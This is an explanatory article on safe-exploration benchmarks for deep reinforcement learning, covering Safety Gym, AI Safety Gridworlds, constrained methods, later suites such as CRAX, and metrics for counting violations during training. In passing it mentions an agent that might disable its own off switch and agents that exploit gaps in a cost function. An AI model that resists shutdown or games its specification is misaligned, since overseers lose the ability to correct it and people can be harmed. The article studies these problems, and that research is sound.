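# Safe exploration benchmarks for deep reinforcement learning and how they count constraint violations during training

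## Why learning by trial and error needs its own safety measure

Safe exploration is the problem of keeping harmful events rare while a machine learns by trial and error, as well as afterwards. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what happens, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The program has to try actions before it knows what they do, so some of them may be dangerous. Researchers study the problem mostly in simulation, using benchmark suites that place robots among hazards and record how often they violate safety constraints while learning. One widely used suite is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019).

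A small wheeled robot has to reach a goal on a flat floor while avoiding hazards scattered around the goal, such as patches of wet concrete. The program that controls the robot is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. The state is a complete description of the environment at one moment: the robot's position and speed, and the positions of the goal and every patch. The observation is what the agent receives, which may be less than the state (here, readings from a few motion sensors and a distance sensor). An action is what the agent does in one time step, such as turning a little or driving forward. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that here is positive when the robot gets closer to the goal and negative when it moves away. One run of, say, 1,000 steps is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return.

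A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights to increase the expected return. The expected return is the average over many episodes, which is used because chance affects the environment and, usually, the policy. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its introduction to the field, explains these standard terms in more detail.

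At the start of training the weights are random, so the robot drives roughly at random. Some of its movements happen to bring it closer to the goal, and the learning algorithm makes those movements more likely. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict. An agent has to explore, because it can't find a better policy by only repeating what already works. But the procedure doesn't distinguish harmless experiments from harmful ones. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training, with people working nearby. A fence or an automatic shut-off is enough for an arm, but such simple physical measures may not be available for a machine that has to move among people.

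### Safe at the end, or safe on the way

A robot that drives safely after training may have done a lot of damage while learning. Suppose two training runs produce the same careful policy, but the robot drove through wet concrete 200 times in one run and 20,000 times in the other. Testing the finished policies would not reveal this difference.

Harm during training hardly matters in a simulator, which is where most training took place in 2019. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training to move into the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate well enough. Much of the practical case for measuring harm during learning depends on that forecast. Evaluation practice has been slow to change. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) cites several benchmark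 studies that compare algorithms only by the return and cost of the final policy.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, presents eight safety problems, each set on a board of at most ten by ten cells. Most concern other matters, such as whether an agent will disable its own off switch, and only one, island navigation, deals with safe exploration. In it, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island to a goal. It earns 50 points for arriving, loses a point for every step, and breaks if it enters the water, which ends the episode. At every step the agent also receives its distance to the nearest water cell, so it has the information it would need to stay dry from the start. The safety requirement is that this distance stay above zero "even during learning".

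Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. They used 20 seeds (random starting numbers) to show how much results vary by chance, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms solved the task, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. Water breaks the robot, so training one competent robot this way would wreck more than 100 others. Neither algorithm had a way to treat the distance reading as a constraint, so the reading made no difference.

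This is unsurprising, and it is little evidence about algorithms designed for safe exploration. Leike and colleagues' lasting contribution was to plot a running total of steps into the water next to the usual curve of returns. That total distinguishes a clean training run from a destructive one. The island environment has also stayed in use. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning (2025)* ran four versions of it, with different positions for the start, the goal and the water, alongside tasks from Safety Gym.

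The gridworld was a limited test bed, though. The agent sees the whole board and has only four moves, and Leike and colleagues named 3D worlds with physics as the next step. Ray and colleagues noted that the gridworlds included only one environment for safe exploration. Elsewhere, environments and evaluation procedures generally varied from paper to paper before 2019, which made methods hard to compare.

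### A limit instead of a fine

Measuring harm separately from success requires recording it separately. So the agent in these benchmarks receives a second number at every step, the cost, which by default in Safety Gym is 1 if something unsafe happened in that step and 0 otherwise. A robot that spends 40 steps of an episode in wet concrete has a cost of 40 for that episode, however quickly it reached the goal. The designer then chooses a cost limit, *d*, and the task becomes

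$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, *r* and *c* are the reward and the cost at step *t*, *T* is the last step of the episode, and 𝔼 is the average over episodes the policy would produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most *d*. The standard Safety Gym tests use *d* = 25 with episodes of 1,000 steps, so an acceptable policy may violate the constraints on up to 2.5% of its steps on average.

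A problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A plain Markov decision process has a reward but no separate costs, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The general definition of a CMDP allows several costs, each with its own limit, and often discounts later steps. In the partially observable version, the next state still depends on the full state, but the agent's observation may leave out part of it. For example, a robot may sense where a moving obstacle is but not which way it is heading, so it may have to remember earlier observations to act well.

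The CMDP formula constrains the policy the agent ends up with, not the thousands it passes through during training. Ray and colleagues concede that the framework alone does not determine how to achieve or evaluate safe exploration. Evaluating it also requires choosing how to add up violations over a whole training run, and researchers disagree about that choice.

Ray and colleagues make two objections to replacing a constraint with a penalty for unsafe steps in the reward. The agent would then maximise the sum of *r* − λ*c*, with a fixed penalty λ, and any ordinary algorithm would do. One objection is that the designer can't work out the right λ from a safety requirement before running the algorithm. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer probably has some idea of what collision rate is tolerable. But the fine that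 produces that rate depends on the pay per trip and on what the car can learn to do, and if the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable.

In practice, a penalty for unsafe behavior can be hard to set. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot collected reward but violated the constraint heavily. With a penalty of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. A designer could try values in between, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) stress in *Position* that each guess requires a full training run. In their own example, it took seven runs to reach a target of 50% zero weights in a neural network. For safe exploration, repeated runs are worse than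 a waste of computing time because each one causes more accidents.

There may also be no penalty weight λ that produces the best policy. Suppose the wheeled robot can drive straight through the concrete, for a return of 20 and a cost of 50 per episode, or go around it, for a return of 10 and no cost. With a limit of 25 on the average cost, the best policy drives straight through in half of the episodes and goes around in the rest, for an average return of 15 and an average cost of 25. If a penalty replaces the limit, driving straight is worth 20 − 50λ and going around is worth 10, so the two are equal at λ = 0.2. Below that value, the robot always drives straight and breaks the limit, and above it, the robot always goes around and gives up return that the limit would have allowed. At 0.2, every mixture of the two scores the same, so the penalty doesn't favor the half-and-half mixture.

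This problem is not limited to artificial examples like this one. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, trace it to the fact that a problem with only a reward always has an optimal policy without randomness, while in some CMDPs every optimal policy is random. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple constrained problem in which maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards cannot produce the best policy, whatever the weights.

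A limit on average cost permits bad episodes as long as good ones balance them. A robot could drive through wet concrete every other episode and still meet the limit, which doesn't seem safe to me. The framework also lets a designer set stricter limits, on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, the average cost over the worst episodes, or the expected cost in each state. The standard Safety Gym tests use the plain average.

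The other objection to fixed penalties is that even a λ that eventually produces a safe policy does not enforce a limit during training. Ray and colleagues suggest that constraints solve this problem too, provided that the algorithm achieves "constraint-satisfying exploration", and their claim depends largely on that condition. A stated limit sets a standard for every stage of training, and most of the evidence from these benchmarks concerns whether algorithms meet it. Penalties are sometimes appropriate, and even Ramirez and colleagues, who argue strongly against them, accept them for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold.

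### The kinds of algorithm

Comparisons on these benchmarks include PPO and TRPO, standard algorithms that limit how far each update can change the policy. Both ignore the safety constraints, so their results show how many violations occur when an agent is trained only to maximize reward.

Lagrangian methods subtract weighted cost from reward, as a fixed penalty does, but they adjust the weight during training. The weight rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Adding this to PPO or TRPO gives PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. The designer no longer has to search for λ, but the two-routes problem partly remains. In that example, the weight would probably hover around 0.2 while the policy switched between the two routes. The weight also responds to violations that have already happened, so these methods can't guarantee safety at the start of training.

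Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a version of TRPO. At every update, CPO computes a new step that respects the constraints, which is meant to keep each intermediate policy close to the limit.

Action correction leaves the policy unchanged but replaces a proposed action, before it reaches the motors, with the nearest one that a learned model predicts to be safe.

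Model-based methods learn to predict what happens next and use the predictions to choose or train actions, so the agent can make some of its mistakes in its predictions instead of in the environment. Ray and colleagues were particularly interested in these methods because standard methods that keep neither a model nor a store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", which limits how far they can reduce the harm they do.

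### Whether a cost function only moves the problem

Constrained reinforcement learning assumes that someone has written down the right cost function. Much work on AI safety starts from the observation that people are bad at writing down what they want, and that an agent will exploit whatever they left out. If a designer lists wet concrete as a hazard but forgets the cat, the robot can run over the cat without any violation being counted. On this view, constrained reinforcement learning moves the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function.

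Ray and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the two lines of work can be combined. Techniques that learn a reward function from human judgements or demonstrations can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that separating the two makes learning easier, because "do" and "don't" are different kinds of instruction and an algorithm that uses this distinction has less to search through. Costs might also carry over between tasks better than rewards. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, while a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. The desired behaviour still has to be specified, and the claim that a separate cost makes this more tractable was a guess in 2019.

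Later work partly supports the guess. Lindner and colleagues inferred constraints from demonstrations in a driving simulator, where the demonstrators had different, unknown goals but obeyed the same rules. The inferred constraints transferred safely to new tasks, whereas methods that tried to learn a reward from the same kind of data often produced unsafe driving. But Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that constraints learned from demonstrations tend to forbid everything the demonstrator happened not to do. They address this by using demonstrations of several tasks, since tasks can share constraints. A kitchen robot, for example, should avoid breaking plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

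The test closest to the benchmarks is less encouraging. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) learned constraints on two Safety Gym tasks, driving to a goal and pushing a box to a goal, and then swapped them. A simple robot learning to push had a true cost of 54.5 per episode with constraints from the driving task, against 26.2 with constraints from the pushing task. Constraints from the pushing task were far too strict for driving. They cut the robot's cost from 27.9 to 4.5, but its return fell from 13.9 to 0.5, so it was barely doing the task. Swapping constraints between two different robots on the driving task worked better. With constraints learned from a car-like robot, the simple robot kept most of its return, but its cost rose to 41.0.

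The true rule, to stay out of the hazards, was the same in every case, but the learned approximation of it did not transfer, partly because the demonstrations came from expert agents that were themselves poor at pushing boxes. Safety Gym avoids this problem by supplying hand-written cost functions.

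## What the benchmark suites contain

Safety Gym consists of an environment-builder, which lets researchers assemble simulated worlds from standard parts, and a set of 27 ready-made environments for comparing algorithms. Both use MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how objects move and collide. Ray and colleagues drew on practical safety problems in robotics but did not try to simulate any exactly.

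### Robots, tasks and obstacles

The ready-made environments use three robots. Point, the simplest, moves in a flat plane with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards and backwards. Car has two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel, and must coordinate both motors even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random actions should keep it upright and move it some distance, which gives an untrained agent something to learn from.

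Each robot can have one of three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives into a marked circle, which then moves to a new place while everything else stays where it is. In Button, it touches the highlighted button among several, and the environment then highlights another. In Push, it pushes a box into a marked circle. The builder can restrict the reward to completed goals, but the ready-made environments also reward progress towards them.

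Five kinds of obstacle can produce costs:

- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive straight through, like the patches of wet concrete.
- Vases are small, light blocks that the robot should not touch or move.
- Pillars are rigid and fixed in place.
- Buttons produce a cost when the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are moving blocks. In *engine.py*, the file of Safety Gym's code that defines the environments, each gremlin travels by default in a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres.

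Avoiding these obstacles takes different skills. A pillar physically blocks the robot, but the robot can move into a hazard. Gremlins move, so they can hit a robot that is standing still. Pressing a particular button can be the goal at one moment and a violation the next.

Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no obstacles that count toward constraint violations, level 1 has some and level 2 has more. This gives 18 constrained environments and 9 unconstrained ones, which researchers can use to check whether an algorithm can learn the task. Training on all 18 with several seeds takes a lot of compute, so Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six for groups with limited compute. Four of the six use Point, and the other two are the level 1 Goal task with Car and with Doggo.

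According to the *Goal* page in the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 suite that carries over these environments, level 1 has eight hazards and one vase, and level 2 has ten of each. The vase at level 1 produces no cost, so the number of obstacles that count rises from 8 to 20. Their density rises by only about 40%, because the area in which they can appear also grows, from 3 by 3 metres to 4 by 4. Safety-Gymnasium lists fewer obstacles for the Push task: two hazards and one pillar at level 1, and four of each at level 2.

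The layout changes at the start of every episode. The code in *engine.py* draws a random position for each object and rejects any position too close to another object. If 100 attempts fail for one object, the code discards the layout and starts again. It also checks that the robot does not start the episode already violating a constraint. Ray and colleagues randomised the layouts because many earlier benchmarks, including the Atari games, could be solved with little or no generalisation. An agent that always met the same layout could memorise one safe route without learning to avoid hazards in general.

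### One step of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 combines the Point robot, the Goal task and level 1. In Safety-Gymnasium's version, the agent receives 60 numbers at each step. The robot's motion sensors supply 12 of them. Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page lists these sensors as an accelerometer, a speed sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, which return three numbers each. The other 48 come from three distance sensors with 16 readings each, one for the goal, one for hazards and one for vases.

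The agent responds with two numbers between −1 and 1, one for turning and one for driving. By default the simulator then advances the physics by ten small increments and calculates the reward. The reward is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal, with a bonus for arriving. The cost for that step is 1 if the robot is inside any of the eight hazards and 0 otherwise. Touching the vase does not affect the cost. The episode continues after a violation and ends after 1,000 steps.

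A rough calculation suggests that an agent can't stay within a cost limit of 25 by luck. OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses a hazard radius of 0.2 metres in its code for these tasks. Eight such circles cover about 11% of a 3-by-3-metre area, so a robot that ignored hazards and spent its time evenly across that area would have a cost of about 110 per episode, more than four times the limit. The calculation is rough because, in practice, robots don't spread their time evenly and can leave the area.

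Level 2 has more than one source of cost. The environment returns a separate cost for each kind of violation, along with an aggregate, which is either their sum or, in the ready-made environments, 1 if any of them is above zero. In those ready-made environments, a robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard has an aggregate cost of 1, not 2. Some obstacles have several costs. In *engine.py*, a gremlin can produce one cost when the robot touches it and another when the robot comes within 0.2 metres.

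The standard tests apply a single limit to the aggregate cost, which makes results easy to compare but discards information. The aggregate counts unsafe steps rather than accidents, so a robot that takes ten steps to cross a hazard has a higher cost than one that briefly hits three vases. Driving through a hazard faster also lowers the cost. A researcher who cares more about some accidents than others can constrain the separate costs instead, or change the cost functions.

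The environment supplies the costs but sets neither the cost limit nor the form of the constraint. The limit of 25 comes from Ray and colleagues' experiments, and later suites have mostly copied it. Returns from two studies that use PointGoal1 with different limits are not directly comparable, because changing the limit changes the problem.

### What pseudo-lidar leaves out

Real lidar measures distance by sending out light and timing the reflection. Safety Gym's natural lidar works somewhat like this, tracing rays from the robot until they hit something. The default is pseudo-lidar, which instead reads the objects' positions directly from the simulator and sorts them into bins by direction. Ray and colleagues prefer pseudo-lidar because it behaves better for some types of object.

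With 16 bins, each covers 22.5 degrees around the robot. For each hazard, the code calculates the direction and distance from the robot and finds the matching bin. If several hazards fall into one bin, only the nearest counts, and a bin with no hazard reads 0. By default, neighbouring bins also "alias into each other", so a hazard near the edge of one bin affects the reading in the next. The same procedure runs separately for vases, the goal and every other kind of object the agent can sense.

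Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page gives two formulas for turning a distance *D* into a reading. Without a maximum range, the reading is

$$O = e^{-\alpha D}$$

where α sets how fast it falls with distance. With a maximum range, which is 3 metres in the Goal tasks, the page gives the reading as *D*/*D*<sub>max</sub>. That is probably a mistake. An object right next to the robot would read almost 0, the same as an empty bin, and the page itself describes a display that gets brighter as an object gets closer. The intended formula is almost certainly 1 − *D*/*D*<sub>max</sub>, which gives 0.5 for a hazard 1.5 metres away and 0.8 for one at 0.6 metres. If both are in the same bin, the agent receives 0.8 and nothing about the farther one.

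The code passes only positions to the pseudo-lidar function, so the readings don't include an object's velocity. This matters in the Button tasks, where a gremlin approaching the robot and one moving away can produce identical readings, but hardly matters in PointGoal1, where almost nothing moves except the robot. The readings also omit how many objects share a bin, objects beyond the maximum range, and the robot's position in the arena. The default observation doesn't include the time left in the episode.

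In other ways pseudo-lidar gives an algorithm better information than a physical robot's sensor would. It has no noise, it recognises every type of object perfectly, and one type of object never blocks the view of another, so the robot can detect a hazard directly behind a pillar. Researchers can switch to natural lidar, but Safety-Gymnasium warns that this makes the tasks significantly harder.

### The suites that followed

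Safety Gym depended on *mujoco-py*, a Python interface to MuJoCo that its developers stopped supporting after 2021, so it became increasingly awkward to install. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium*, which works with MuJoCo directly. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots, which had tended to wobble, and added a racing car and a four-legged "ant".

Safety-Gymnasium includes more than tasks with obstacles on a floor. In its Velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for moving forward but must stay below a speed limit. In Circle, the robot earns reward for following a circular path that lies partly outside the permitted zone. Other environments replace the distance sensors with camera images, or split control of one body among several agents that must keep it safe together. In another set, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball while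 keeping some finger joints within a narrower range than they can physically reach. In one of these tasks, a joint that can bend 20 degrees either way incurs a cost whenever it bends more than 10 degrees.

In *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, Gronauer (2022) aimed more modestly to collect environments from earlier papers in one code base and test five algorithms on them. The framework could be used to study safe exploration, but Gronauer placed that outside the scope of the work. This is a significant omission for a suite whose environments look so much like Safety Gym's. A researcher who adopts its evaluation along with its environments learns whether the final policy is safe, but not how much the agent violated constraints during training.

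*GUARD* also places robots among obstacles, with a wider choice of both. It offers robot arms and a drone as well as walking and swimming robots, and adds tasks called Chase and Defense to Goal and Push. Some obstacles float in the air, which makes avoiding them a three-dimensional problem for the drone. One sample configuration switches off the rule that every cost is 0 or 1.

Three other suites test quite different things. Safe-control-gym (2022) is closer to control engineering. Ji and colleagues describe it as letting researchers impose constraints on a robot and disturb its inputs, state or physical properties, such as mass. This tests whether a policy remains safe when the robot does not behave as expected. HASARD (2025) uses ViZDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter *Doom*, so the agent has to recognise danger from what it sees on the screen. SafeOR-Gym (2025)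 uses problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, where a violation means breaking an operating constraint rather than hitting something.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), the newest suite, is designed for speed. Reinforcement learning needs millions of simulated steps, and most safety benchmarks run the simulation on ordinary processors, which can leave the much faster graphics chip that trains the neural network idle. CRAX runs the whole process on the graphics chip, where thousands of copies of an environment can run at once. On the same machine, Safety-Gymnasium reached at most 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task, while CRAX reached about 340,000 on a humanoid task and about a million on two others, 25 to 180 times as fast. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few copies ran.

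Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one GPU, would have taken nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium. The shorter run time lets researchers use more seeds and tune every algorithm properly. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment, while most of the CRAX experiments used ten.

CRAX has eight tasks, each with three levels. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity are harder or modified versions of tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. In Push, for example, the goal itself moves at levels 2 and 3. The other four are new:

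- In Height, a humanoid has to move forward under an imaginary low ceiling.
- In Pathway, a two-legged walker has to place its feet between hazards.
- In Lift, a six-legged "spider" has to walk while keeping two, three or four of its feet off the ground.
- In Reach, a robot arm has to touch a target without passing over hazards.

Costs in CRAX come from hazards, excessive speed, excessive height, forbidden contact with the ground and leaving a permitted area. Many of these costs depend on how severe the violation is. In Goal, a robot halfway between the edge and the centre of a round hazard incurs half the cost of one at the centre, and costs from several hazards add up. In Pathway, the cost grows with the square of the depth, so barely touching a hazard adds very little. This is arguably more realistic than counting every violation as 1, but it changes the meaning of the cost limit. CRAX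 and Safety Gym both use a limit of 25, which in Safety Gym means 25 unsafe steps. In CRAX's Goal task, it could mean 50 steps halfway into a hazard, or far more near the edge. Tomilin and colleagues warn that scores on the inherited tasks, except Velocity, are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores.

The four suites in the table below also differ in how their own published tests treat violations during training.

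| Suite | What it tests | Violations during training | State of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | Three robots, three tasks, five kinds of obstacle | Average cost per step over the whole run | Archived |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) | Environments collected from earlier papers | Outside the scope of its tests | Archived, last changed in July 2023 |
| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Safety Gym's tasks, plus speed limits, cameras, several agents and robotic hands | A chart of how often costs were far above or below the limit; main tables cover final policies | Available, but with little recent activity |
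| CRAX (2026) | Eight tasks and eight body types, simulated on graphics chips | Average cost above the limit, for four algorithms at level 1 | New |

Safety-Gymnasium is the usual recommendation for anyone starting now. A notice on Bullet-Safety-Gym's code, copied in the *Bullet-Safety-Gym* entry of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, directs users to Safety-Gymnasium for actively maintained software. Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. However, in June 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Gymnasium* entry listed the last change to its code as more than a year old. Safety Gym is archived, with no updates expected, but Safety-Gymnasium keeps its environments, so results from 2019 can still be roughly compared with current ones. CRAX may replace both for large comparisons, although it is too new to have many independent results, and its simulator doesn't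 yet support every type of collision that MuJoCo does.

### What robots among hazards cannot represent

The most obvious gap in the suites is human behavior. The closest equivalent to a person in Safety Gym is a gremlin, an object that moves in a small circle, whereas people change direction, misjudge what a robot will do and try to get out of its way. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-Gymnasium does not fully cover the safety considerations of people and machines working together, and that simulation results may not transfer to complex real applications.

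Some of the uses Ray and colleagues had in mind, such as answering questions about medical emergencies or recommending content to users, don't involve movement. In these cases, the harm may appear much later, or only in someone the system never observes. In Safety Gym, the cost arrives in the same step as the violation and is always correct. An algorithm that depends on this immediate, perfect feedback could do well on every task in the suite and still be useless where harm is delayed or hard to detect.

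Accidents in these environments also have few lasting consequences. When a robot drives into a hazard, the violation is counted, but the robot can drive out again and continue towards the goal. In the island gridworld, by contrast, entering the water ended the episode. The standard costs also don't distinguish minor accidents from catastrophes. A limit on average cost makes some sense for frequent, minor harm, but much less for an accident that must never happen.

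The scale of training is also unrealistic. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps. A run that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode would contain 250,000 of them and still count as a success in these tests. Runs in CRAX last 500 million steps, fifty times as long. Nobody would train a physical robot near people under those conditions, so the benchmarks can indicate which algorithms do less harm while learning, but a good score is not evidence that an algorithm is safe enough to train outside a simulator.

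## How violations during training are counted

A simulator can record the cost of every training step, so a run of 10 million steps produces a list of 10 million zeros and ones. Researchers have to condense that list into one or two numbers to compare algorithms, and they don't agree on how. According to Ray and colleagues, some researchers before Safety Gym plotted cost against training time and judged by eye which curve had fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state, much as Leike and colleagues counted steps into the water.

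### The basic counts

Take a training run of *K* episodes, each *L* steps long, and let *C*<sub>k</sub> be the cost of episode *k*. The cost limit *d* applies to the episodic cost of the current policy, π:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]$$

Researchers estimate a policy's expected number of violations per episode by averaging over the episodes it has just produced. In Ray and colleagues' experiments with the Point and Car robots, each average covered the 30 episodes between updates. Reporting only the average at the end of training leaves out everything that happened earlier. Plotting the averages over the whole run preserves much more of that information, but the curves for two runs can cross several times, and then there is no obvious rule for deciding which run was safer.

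Total cost adds up all the cost in the run, and cost rate divides that total by the number of steps:

$$C_{\text{total}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k \qquad\qquad \rho_c = \frac{C_{\text{total}}}{K L}$$

Neither depends on the cost limit or on when the unsafe steps happened.

Excess cost includes only the part of an episode's cost that lies above the limit. Dividing by the number of episodes and by the limit gives an average overshoot:

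$$\text{average excess} = \frac{1}{K d}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(C_k - d,\; 0)$$

A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by an average of 50% over training. Unsafe steps don't affect this measure if the cost stays below the limit. With a limit of 25, a run with a cost of 24 in every episode scores 0, the same as a run with no unsafe steps.

The number of violating episodes is simpler still:

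$$N = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[C_k > d]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the episode's cost is above the limit and 0 otherwise, so an episode with a cost of 26 counts as much as one with a cost of 1,000. For catastrophic failures, such as a wrecked robot, researchers count every failure instead. They then have to define what counts as one failure, because the standard cost counts unsafe steps rather than accidents.

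These measures can give completely different results. Suppose three training runs each have 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Run A has a cost of 25 in every episode. Run B alternates between costs of 0 and 50. Run C has a cost of 250 in each of the first ten episodes and 0 after that.

| Measure | Run A (steady) | Run B (alternating) | Run C (bad start) |
|---|---|---|---|
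| Total cost | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Average excess, as a fraction of the limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Violating episodes | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Cost of the last episode | 25 | 50 | 0 |

The robot takes 2,500 unsafe steps in each of the three runs, so total cost and cost rate are the same for all of them. The run with the bad start has the highest excess cost, and the alternating run has the most violating episodes. Someone who looked only at the last episode would pick the run with the bad start as the safest.

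Cost rate and average excess also depend on the length of the run. If run C continued for another 900 episodes without a violation, its cost rate would fall to 0.0025 and its average excess to 0.09, although the robot would have done the same damage. Its total cost would stay at 2,500 and its number of violating episodes at 10.

### The argument over cost rate

Ray and colleagues chose cost rate, and called the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial". Their main reason was that it corresponds directly to outcomes, since a lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. They also found it more intuitive than total cost. It allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, although they concede that a much longer run can "average away" a bad start. Cost rate is also easy to check against the limit, because the average training episode met the limit if ρ<sub>c</sub>*L*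 ≤ *d*. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the highest acceptable cost rate is 0.025.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" favors cost rate over excess cost because equal sums of costs typically mean equal amounts of risk. If every unsafe step does about the same harm, the three runs in the table did the same damage, and excess cost is misleading because it leaves out accidents that happened below the limit. Safety Gym's hazards arguably work like this, since the 26th unsafe step, the first over the limit, does no more harm than the 25th. But if the designer chose the limit because serious harm starts there, only the steady run was acceptable.

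Ray and colleagues judged cost rate a good measure on balance, but they admit one weakness. A run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a run with a constant cost, and they consider the unstable run "clearly less desirable". Run B differs from run A in this way.

The weakness matters in practice because Lagrangian methods tend to make costs oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillating costs or an overshoot that settled slowly in most Safety Gym environments. The penalty weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it is too high by the time the cost comes down. The policy becomes overcautious, the weight falls, and the cost climbs again. Stooke and colleagues damped these oscillations by making the weight respond to the current size of the violation as well as its accumulated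 total. They measured the result with excess cost, which is the sum of the positive part of *J*<sub>C</sub> − *d* over all learning iterations.

CRAX uses a normalised version. Tomilin and colleagues call it cumulative violation, or CumViol, and it is equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{b - a}\int_a^b \max\Big(\frac{\hat{C}(t)}{d} - 1,\; 0\Big)\,dt$$

where Ĉ(*t*) is the episodic cost after *t* environment steps, and training runs from step *a* to step *b*. This is the average excess from the table with an integral in place of the sum. It picks up violations that a table of final costs would miss: on one CRAX task, three of the four algorithms scored this way exceeded the limit during training and then finished within it. A score of zero needs some care, because it may only mean that the task was easy. On two other tasks no method ever exceeded the limit, and even unconstrained PPO finished below it.

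A less obvious weakness of excess cost is that it depends on how many episodes researchers average before subtracting the limit. Run B has an average excess of 0.5 when each episode counts separately. If the episodes are averaged in pairs, every pair has a mean cost of 25 and the excess is zero. In practice, researchers average over many more than two episodes. CRAX logs costs once every million steps, which is enough for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. If each logged value is an average over all of them, CumViol captures slow swings in cost, such as those Stooke and colleagues describe, but not a policy that exceeds the limit in every other episode while its average cost stays within the limit.

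### Scores relative to PPO

The 18 constrained Safety Gym environments differ a lot in how dangerous they are, so averaging raw costs across them would give the most dangerous ones the most weight. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each result by what unconstrained PPO obtained in the same environment:

$$\bar{J}_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}} \qquad \bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_C - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_C^{\text{PPO}} - d)} \qquad \bar{\rho}_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}$$

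These are the normalised return, constraint violation and cost rate. The constant ε, one millionth, prevents division by zero. PPO's return and episodic cost are averages over its last five epochs (rounds of collecting data and updating the policy), while its cost rate comes from the last epoch alone. PPO scores 1 on all three measures by construction. Ray and colleagues average each algorithm's scores over environments and seeds.

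A normalised cost rate doesn't show whether training met the limit. If PPO has a cost rate of 0.1 in one environment, the limit of 0.025 corresponds to a normalised score of 0.25. If PPO's rate is 0.05 in another, the limit corresponds to 0.5. An algorithm that scores 0.3 in both has broken the limit in the first and met it in the second, but this difference is lost when the scores are averaged across environments.

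The violation score can also become very large when PPO's cost is only slightly above the limit. If the limit is 25 and PPO ends with a cost of 26, an algorithm that ends with 30 gets a violation score of 5, although both are close to the limit. Safety Gym mostly avoids this because PPO is far above the limit in its constrained environments, but anyone who uses the formula on milder tasks should check that this is still true. The scores also depend on how much cost the reference PPO incurs, so a PPO implementation that earns more reward by violating the constraints more makes every other algorithm look safer.

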